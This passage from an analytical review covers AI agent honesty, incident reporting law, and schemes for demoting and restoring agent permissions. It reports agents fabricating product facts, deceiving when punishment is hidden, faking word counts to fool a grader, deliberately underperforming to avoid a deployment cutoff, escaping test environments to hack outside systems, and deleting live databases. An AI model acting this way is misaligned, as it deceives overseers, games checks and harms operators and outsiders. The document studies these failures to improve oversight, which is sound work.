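Other experiments varied the consequences of lying. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants competed for sales, and polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals did little to stop them from inventing facts about their goods. A warning that described the penalty to their reputation reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate stayed above 70% for Gemma and Llama. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) varied whether players in a game could see who punished whom. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was visible, but did so in up to 4.3% of cases when it was hidden or anonymous. Qwen deceived about 21% of the time whether punishment was visible or anonymous.

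These results suggest that penalties for lying can deter some models, but they do not show whether penalties for admitting an error would keep an agent from reporting it. To test this directly, researchers could reuse Guo's unreadable files. They would tell one group of agents that the operator removes file access from any agent that reports a failure, and tell another group that it removes access only from agents it catches hiding one. If the first group reported fewer failures, that would be evidence that the prospect of losing access discourages reporting.

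Training could produce a similar effect without any threat in the instructions. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct answers. This kind of training gives one score to a whole response, so if a model writes a wrong answer followed by "this attempt failed", the low score discourages both the mistake and the admission. When the researchers stopped the low score from penalizing the admission in three pairs of training runs, the share of failures that models disclosed rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

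This closely resembles punishing people for honest reports, but other results from the same study weaken the parallel. Across 20 ordinary runs, the models disclosed an average of 63% of their failures after training, compared with 68% for the starting model. If blame for admissions were the main influence, disclosure should have fallen in most runs, but half ended with a higher rate than the starting model. Final disclosure rates ranged from 26% to 90%, although the share of puzzles solved varied only from 34% to 49%. When training does not reward candour, how candid a model becomes may depend largely on chance.

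### Training a model to confess

A developer can also reward the admission itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that it tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession. It must list the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any doubts or difficult judgement calls.
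3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, which includes whether it is complete.
4. The training applies that score only to the confession. The reward for the original answer stays the same, even if the model admits that it cheated.

In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, and this often fooled a grader that was bad at counting. The same grader also scored the model's confessions. During training, the grader got worse at spotting bad letters, but the share of failures the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

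*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that tricks the grader of its answer might not trick the grader of its confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of earning the reward, while a trick has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the confession grader accepts a false confession 50% of the time and a true one 90% of the time.

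| What the model produces | Chance of reward if honest | Chance of reward if dishonest | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 10% | 50% | The trick |
| The confession | 90% | 50% | Admitting the trick |

It is easier for the model to be honest in the confession because it can point to the exact line of code where it cheated, and the grader only has to check that line. The grader does not have to be perfect, because the reward favors honesty as long as a true confession is more likely to earn it than a false one.

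The table also shows that, under this method, training still favours the trick, because confessing carries no penalty. Kaplow and Shavell warned of the same problem with firms that could dump waste and then confess without punishment. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to confess to would be higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

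Most of the missed violations came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot make a model confess an error it has not detected. A confession may also leave out problems that nobody asked about. For example, an agent might truthfully confirm that it sent every refund but not mention that it left a copy of the customer list in a public folder. Barak and colleagues think that reading a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal such unexpected problems.

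Confessions can also omit motives. Some tests check whether a model will fail on purpose by telling it that the developer will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it was trying to stay under the limit. An investigator needs that information to tell a mistake from recklessness.

The promise that confessing brings no penalty also applies only during training. If a developer collected confessions from agents at work and used them to penalise the original answers in the next round of training, admitting a fault would again lead to a penalty.

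How far such training carries over to new situations is uncertain. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that models trained to admit factual errors also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives under questioning. But OpenAI had rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and the GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues later tested still misled users in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

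### What companies have to report

Even an agent that reports all its errors may report them only to its operator, who can keep them private. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that companies avoid publishing agents' failures because they worry about their reputations, so the public hears mainly about dramatic cases, such as the deleted Replit database. Companies discover many subtler failures internally, and nobody collects them. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no count of the failures companies know about but don't publish.

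*Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), describes two duties to report serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act. The first, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. It took effect on August 2, 2026, but probably has little effect yet, because the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The second requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice gives the details.

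California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

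These duties leave most agent errors unreported. Article 73 applies only when there is harm, so it doesn't cover near misses. A shop whose agent sent a hundred refunds to the wrong accounts would probably not have to report it under either law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models.

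California bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. These protections help someone who exposes an employer's wrongdoing, but they do much less for an engineer who admits giving an agent the wrong password, or for a company that reports itself.

### What experts want in a report

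Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on how to report attacks on AI agents. Each expert contributed on their own specialism and did not necessarily endorse the whole paper, so it is informed advice rather than a survey. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include the agent's messages and reasoning, what it read from and wrote to memory, and whose permissions it was using each time it called a tool. Reports should also distinguish what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. If a person had to approve each step but clicked "approve" without looking, the agent had more autonomy in practice than it was officially given.

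Much of this evidence disappears unless somebody saves it as the agent works. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who slowly plants false memories in an agent may go unnoticed for longer. The experts also want records that nobody can secretly alter, because an agent controlled by an attacker might change its own logs.

Detailed reports can also expose trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might target a company to force it to publish a revealing report. Fear of losing secrets could therefore discourage companies from reporting, even if they faced no penalty. The paper suggests copying the EU's protections for people who report aviation errors, including the removal of names. The suggestion is sensible, but the EU designed these protections mainly for individual pilots and engineers. An AI developer cannot easily stay anonymous when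 it is the only company that sells the model involved.

### Investigating companies that came forward

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

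There is a good case for investigating, because the agents harmed outsiders and a regulator can't rely on a company's own account of why. Anthropic has already withdrawn its first explanation. An investigation is not a punishment, and a Commission order for both companies to keep such tests off the internet would be a protective restriction.

A large fine would be riskier, because AI developers have no equivalent of the protection that EU rules give pilots who report inadvertent breaches. If the Commission fined both companies and gave them no credit for coming forward, other developers might disclose less. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and other developers might stop looking for theirs, which would leave them with nothing to disclose.

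The Commission could reduce that risk by stating how much disclosure lowers a fine, and by reserving the heaviest fines for recklessness or concealment. The lower fine matters most for incidents that only the developer could have discovered. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may notice and complain, so a developer that stays silent already risks being found out.

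## How should an AI agent's permissions be reduced and restored after an incident?

An operator whose agent has just deleted a customer's records must decide within minutes what the agent may still do, whereas a regulator can take months to decide whether to fine a developer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, recommend that companies assess what an agent can do separately from what it may do. A company can then reduce an agent's permissions immediately, without first showing that the agent is less capable than previously thought.

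Several groups proposed rules in 2026 for reducing and restoring an agent's permissions. The rules generally let software demote an agent at once, but they differ on what should trigger a demotion and who may promote the agent. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a scheme in which a person must approve each increase in autonomy, while reductions need no authorisation. Other schemes let an agent regain permissions automatically once the evidence supports it, up to a limit that people set.

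### What should trigger a demotion?

An agent can have a separate level for each skill, as Weber and Taneja (2026) propose in *The Digital Apprentice*. It starts by only observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Software tracks the share of its outputs that people have to correct. To move up from drafting, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, as well as a person's approval. Software demotes the skill if corrections exceed a second limit or if the work becomes too unfamiliar. (Taken literally, the requirement to improve would block a perfect agent, whose correction rate could not fall below zero.)

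*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. Each level requires certain evidence, such as a low share of editing sessions that end without a check. Software demotes the agent if its results worsen, either in live work or on a fixed set of tasks that engineers replay. This could catch a bad model upgrade before it causes an incident.

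Other proposals reduce an agent's permissions only after something goes wrong. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) ranks permissions from reading files, through drafting, sending messages and running code, up to spending money or deleting things. An agent moves down after a verified incident or a sustained fall in its reputation score. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has four levels with job titles from "Intern" to "Principal", and any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

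A permission can also become unsafe when the agent has done nothing wrong. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) links each permission to the evidence that justified it. If a company tested a trading agent only in calm markets, the agent's limits shrink when prices become volatile and can recover when the evidence applies again. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) add a ceiling that only the user can raise. Below it, permissions can shrink freely and grow with evidence. The user also lists which changes leave a permission in force. Any other change, such as a new model or a move from testing to release, suspends the permission.

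| Proposal | Trigger | What the agent loses | Who decides | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar work | Independence in one skill | Software demotes, a person promotes | Fewer corrections and a person's approval |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Worse results in replays or live work | Its level for one class of task | Software demotes | Meeting the level's evidence requirements again |
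| Su | A verified incident or falling reputation | Its overall level | Software, though a person approves each top-level action | Good verified results over several reviews |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A significant incident at the top level | Its overall level | Software demotes, people promote | A clean record, a verified fix, security tests and sign-off |
| Shajari | Evidence that no longer applies | Any permission or limit | Software, under rules that people set | New or restored evidence |
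| Zhang and Zhang | A change that the user did not allow for | The permission concerned | A monitor outside the agent's control | Evidence below the ceiling, or a new grant from the user |

These six are mostly designs, and none comes with a test of whether demoting an agent after an incident prevents the next one. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot that tested repairing the quality of an agent's answers, without demoting the agent. The average score from an AI judge fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of producing answers. Khan and Kumar K S measured the problem that their evidence requirements address in 45 sessions of one developer's work, and estimated that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended with no independent check after the last edit. Their prototype recorded whether a check ran but not whether it passed,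 so in its current form it could help to promote an agent whose tests had all failed.

In Su's simulation, removing the ladder and fixing the agent at the middle level cut its verified success from 81% to 66%, because it could no longer do tasks that required more authority. This result supports granting authority but is little evidence about withdrawing it. Shajari came closest to testing how demotion works, using simulated trading scenarios in which an agent's authority shrank and recovered, but the agent's own misbehaviour did not trigger the change. Zhang and Zhang proved that an agent cannot exceed the user's ceiling, provided that every protected action passes through a monitor that judges the action's effects correctly and that the agent cannot alter. They have not tried the scheme on real agents.

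Until there is more evidence, the narrower proposals seem the better default. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which an agent is demoted only for the category of incident where it fails too often. Hospitals do something similar when they withdraw a surgeon's privileges for one operation. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's rule, an agent that handles refunds badly might also lose its authority to restart servers. That would make sense if the cause were general, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, but the operator usually won't know the cause on the first day.

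### The flaw in counting reports

Suppose two teams each use an agent for 1,000 tasks a month, and their company demotes any agent with more than five reported errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent made | 10 | 20 |
| Errors the team reported | 9 | 4 |
| Errors nobody reported | 1 | 16 |
| Decision under the rule | Demote | Leave alone |

The company demotes the better agent, and Team A learns that it can keep its agent next month by reporting five errors instead of nine, without preventing any.

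Several of the proposals have this flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance requires zero critical incidents before a promotion, so an employee who reports one delays the promotion of an agent that the whole team may want to use more freely. Su's requirement that someone verify an incident filters out false reports but doesn't uncover incidents that nobody reported. A correction rate has the same weakness, because an agent looks worse when its reviewer is careful than when its reviewer approves everything.

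Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planting errors to test the reviewers. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the agent's real error rate is probably about twice the recorded rate.

A company could also detect errors without relying on either team. If software compares every payment with the matching order and catches 80% of each agent's errors, it will find about eight from Team A's agent and 16 from Team B's, correctly showing that Team B's agent made more. This works for errors that leave a recognisable trace, but software is less likely to detect that an agent gave a customer bad advice.

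Random audits can find errors of any kind, but small audits are unreliable. If the company checks 100 of each team's 1,000 tasks, it will find, on average, one error by A's agent and two by B's. But B's agent will look worse in only about 60% of such audits, and A's will look worse in about one in six. The company would need to check many more tasks, or combine several months of audits, before it could fairly demote one agent but not the other.

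As with pilots, heavier consequences for concealment help only if concealed errors are reasonably likely to be discovered. When an audit finds an unreported error, the company has a protective reason to supervise that agent more closely, because the company evidently doesn't know how often the agent fails. It should be slower to penalise the team, which may not have noticed the error.

The company could also separate the people who study incidents from those who set permissions, as the FAA did when it had NASA run its reporting system. Reviewers would receive every report and tell the people setting permissions about any urgent danger, but not how many reports came from each team. At a small company, one engineer may do both jobs, but that engineer can still use reports to decide where to look, and use audits rather than report counts to estimate how often an agent fails.

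### A deleted table, from first response to restoration

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS at first understood that its hosting company, Railway, could not recover the data, but Railway later recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

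In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own description of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the account. A person who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Reducing the agent's permissions would have protected PocketOS for the time being, but Railway's change protected all its customers, including those whose agents had not yet made this mistake.

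A smaller, hypothetical incident can illustrate how a permission decision might proceed. An employee at a shop asks the agent that maintains its database to clear out an old test table. The agent instead deletes the live table of customer orders, then reports what it did.

**Limiting the action.** Within minutes, the shop withdraws the credential that lets the agent delete tables, both for every copy of the agent and for any other agent to which it has passed work. Telling the agent to stop deleting things is not enough, because it could still delete them if the software let it. The agent can keep answering questions about stock if the shop is confident that the problem is confined to deletions.

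The shop also has to deal with actions already under way. Shajari gives the example of a trade that the system approves and queues before the agent's limit is lowered. Unless the software checks the limit again when it carries out the trade, the trade goes through under the old limit. Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage, for instance if it is halfway through moving orders from one table to another, so the shop needs a safe way to interrupt it.

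Before anyone repairs the damaged database, the shop saves a copy of it as evidence, along with the logs, the agent's instructions, the model version and the permission settings. A person should direct the repair, because an agent trying to fix its own mistake could destroy evidence or do more damage.

The agent's own account is a useful start but may be incomplete. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission. It stopped when a researcher intervened, and explained that it had taken the word "continue" as authorisation. A supervising agent removed one unauthorised package 18 hours later. A fuller review then found 107 unauthorised folders and a damaged register of the agent's skills.

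The shop's instructions require the agent to check when a table was last used before deleting it, but the log shows that the agent skipped this step. Suppose engineers replay the task 20 times on a copy of the database, and the agent skips the check 12 times. When they add a note that the table may contain live orders, the agent does the check every time. This looks like at-risk behaviour, since the agent took a shortcut but stopped doing so when told of the danger.

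The class affects the repair but not the first restriction, which the shop imposed before it knew the cause. A slip would call for clearer table names or a confirmation step. If the agent had kept deleting the table despite a specific warning, the shop should either keep the restriction until the developer changed the model or switch to another model.

**The shop fixes the cause.** It gives the agent separate credentials for test and live data, sets the software to block deletion of any table that someone has used in the past month, and adds a 48-hour undo. It also sends the replay to the model's developer, who can find out whether the model skips similar checks elsewhere. The engineers then run the replay again to check that the fixes work, unlike the FAA inspectors who closed cases before confirming that the airline had corrected anything.

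When a fix takes months, a framework from OWASP, a software security organisation, advises companies to reduce an agent's permissions until their existing controls are sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

In the supervised stage, the agent may propose deletions, but a person has to approve each one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action and distinguishing proposals that were approved unchanged from those that needed correction. If the supervisor corrects the table name every time before approving, the agent has a 100% approval rate even though none of its original proposals was safe. Failures discovered later must also count against the original action, such as when a deletion that looked harmless turns out days later to have removed tax records.

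The person responsible for the database restores the agent's permissions in stages, first letting it delete test tables on its own, and later live tables that the shop can recover. The agent's permissions never extend to permanently deleting live data, however well it performs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that irreversible tasks, including deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones.

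### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to be confident that the agent deletes the wrong table less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, each run would have a 99% chance of success, and the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that fails in 1% of cases or more would therefore get through 300 cases without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases without a failure, which here is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

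| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if the shop allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The shop has to choose the number of runs in advance and count every failure. If it restarts the count whenever the agent fails, an agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually produce 300 clean runs by luck, after about 1,900 attempts on average. Restarting the count is reasonable only if the shop has changed the agent since the failure. In supervised use, a wrong deletion that the supervisor blocked also counts as a failure, even though it did no harm.

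By this standard, the published thresholds are weak. The Cloud Security Alliance requires people to accept more than 95% of an agent's recommendations before it can act alone, but an agent could meet that threshold while being wrong almost one time in 20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces a similar 95% cutoff to a practitioner's article that gave no supporting measurements. The Alliance also requires a minimum of two, four or eight weeks at each level, but an agent might delete only three tables in eight weeks, which is much weaker evidence than 300 varied deletions in one afternoon.

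Whether a 1% error rate is safe depends on the action. At that rate, an agent that sorts 50 customer emails a day misfiles one about every two days, which is probably acceptable, but permanently deleting a live table that often is not.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. If the shop repeats one deletion 300 times, it learns how the agent handles that deletion but little about how it would handle a table with a confusing name. The inference weakens further when anything relevant changes. Zhang and Zhang list changes to the model or its instructions, its tools, the other agents it uses, the stage of the task, the information it trusts and the safeguards around it. If the shop replaces the model, the 300 runs came from an agent it no longer uses. Even an unchanged agent can become more dangerous when it moves from testing code to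 releasing it.

Supervised trials can take too long when an action is rare. If the shop deletes five tables a month, collecting 300 supervised deletions would take five years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. The shop could run 300 varied deletions on copies of its database in a day, but copies differ from live data, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. For an action this rare, making deletions reversible or always requiring approval is much more practical than waiting for enough supervised deletions to show that the agent is reliable.

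### May an operator use a confession to restrict the agent?

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Should the developer take away the agent's permission to delete after learning of the danger from the agent itself?

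The argument for restricting an agent even when it reported its own error is that another deletion would be just as harmful whoever had revealed the danger. Denmark lets managers retrain air traffic controllers or limit their work after a report, and its controllers still report errors. An agent also has less to lose than a controller, since it doesn't depend on a salary. Restricting a deployed agent does not by itself change the model's parameters, and another copy won't know what happened unless someone adds it to that copy's memory or instructions.

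However, many operators do give their agents memories. Su's design also shows the agent its current authority and next review date. Su warns that an agent made to value continued operation would also have something to lose from being shut down, which could lead a capable agent to protect its position. If such an agent has a record of losing permissions whenever it admitted a mistake, it could learn to say less about its mistakes.

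A little evidence suggests that this is not yet a serious problem. Su told models that their bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. On 60 tasks under fixed conditions, they made one false claim of success, compared with none under a neutral instruction. But the tasks were short, their answers were easy to check, and the threat concerned failure in general. Su did not test how agents behave when they expect to lose authority for admitting an error.

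Restricting agents for the mistakes they report could discourage candour even if agents have no motives. Suppose a company tries two models that make the same number of mistakes, but one reports nine in ten of them and the other reports two in ten. If the company restricts agents based on these reports, it will end up giving most of its work to the second model. Developers who notice that candid models lose permissions, and therefore customers, will have less reason to build them.

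Suspending an agent also makes work for the people who run it. An engineer may have to process 400 refunds by hand during the suspension, and could avoid this next time by not asking the agent for a full account of what happened. Training the model to be honest will not remove this incentive, because the extra work falls on the operator. The operator can reduce that work by restricting only the dangerous action, having another agent or a person ready to take over, and restoring the permission promptly once the fix works. Similarly, paying pilots while they are grounded gives them less reason to hide an illness.

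On balance, operators should be able to restrict an agent's permissions to prevent further harm after it admits an error, but should not count the admission against it when they later decide on a promotion. Admitting that it deleted a live table justifies suspending the agent's permission to delete, but admitting that it misspelled a customer's name does not justify any suspension. If an audit finds a similar error that the agent did not report, the restriction should be at least as strict as for a reported one, and the operator should also look for other errors. An agent that stays silent is still better off whenever nobody finds its errors, and only independent detection can reduce that advantage.

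Using confessions in training carries a different risk, because training changes how the model behaves everywhere. OpenAI's method works only if a confession never lowers the score of the original answer. A developer could follow that rule and still use the confession to find the fault, recreate the situation as a test, and train the model to act safely there, using ordinary code to score its actions. The model would then learn not to delete the table, without its confession affecting the score.

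### Which professional practices carry over?

Restricting one kind of task at a time works at least as well for agents as for surgeons, because software can enforce the restriction. Suspending an agent before establishing fault also works at least as well as it does for surgeons. The FAA's indefinite suspension, which lasts until a pilot passes a re-examination, is a good model for restoring an agent's permissions because it ends with evidence of competence. A fixed 90-day suspension makes little sense, because the wait would make an agent no less likely to delete the wrong table and probably would not deter it or any other agent.

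Doctors get notice and a hearing because losing a licence can end a career, and California requires strong proof before revoking a licence. An operator can demote an agent on much weaker evidence. False alarms can still do harm, since customers may wait longer for refunds, and an attacker who knew the rule could trigger demotions to disrupt a business. If an outside body ordered a developer to withdraw a model from hundreds of companies, the developer and those companies would have a good claim to a hearing, even if the model did not.

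A nurse who has been coached on why a shortcut is dangerous can remember the reason on the next ward, but a correction typed into an agent's conversation may disappear when the conversation ends. The operator therefore has to put the correction in the agent's standing instructions or, better, use software that blocks the shortcut.

An agent's record is harder to interpret than a professional's. A surgeon is the same person after changing hospitals, but an agent can keep its name while the operator replaces the model, the instructions and the tools. Its old successes should then count for little. An operator could also hide a bad record by giving an unchanged agent a new name. To prevent both problems, the record should be tied to the model version and its settings.

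The biggest difference between a human professional and an AI agent is that one flaw can affect every copy of the agent. A hospital that suspends a surgeon with shaking hands removes the danger from all its operating theatres, but when a shop suspends an agent that skips safety checks, thousands of other businesses may still be running the same model with permission to delete their data. The response has to resemble grounding a type of aircraft after a defect appears, and only the developer or a regulator is likely to know which other businesses are affected.

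But demoting every copy would often be excessive. In the replication experiments on agent incidents, differences between situations explained far more of the harm than differences between models. If the shop's agent failed because test and live data shared a credential, the most useful warning would go to every operator with the same setup, whichever model they use. If the replays show that the model skips checks in many settings, the warning should go to all the model's users, and the developer may need to restrict it centrally. Zhang and Zhang leave open how to manage authority across a population of agents, and a rule that applies to one agent at a time cannot settle that question.

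After an AI agent makes an error, its developer can run 300 copies of it at once on separate databases to see how often the same task goes wrong. A hospital can't repeat a surgeon's operation this way. Once one operator reports a deletion, the developer can find out within hours how widespread the fault is and test a repair before other businesses lose their data. This depends on the first operator being willing to report the deletion.
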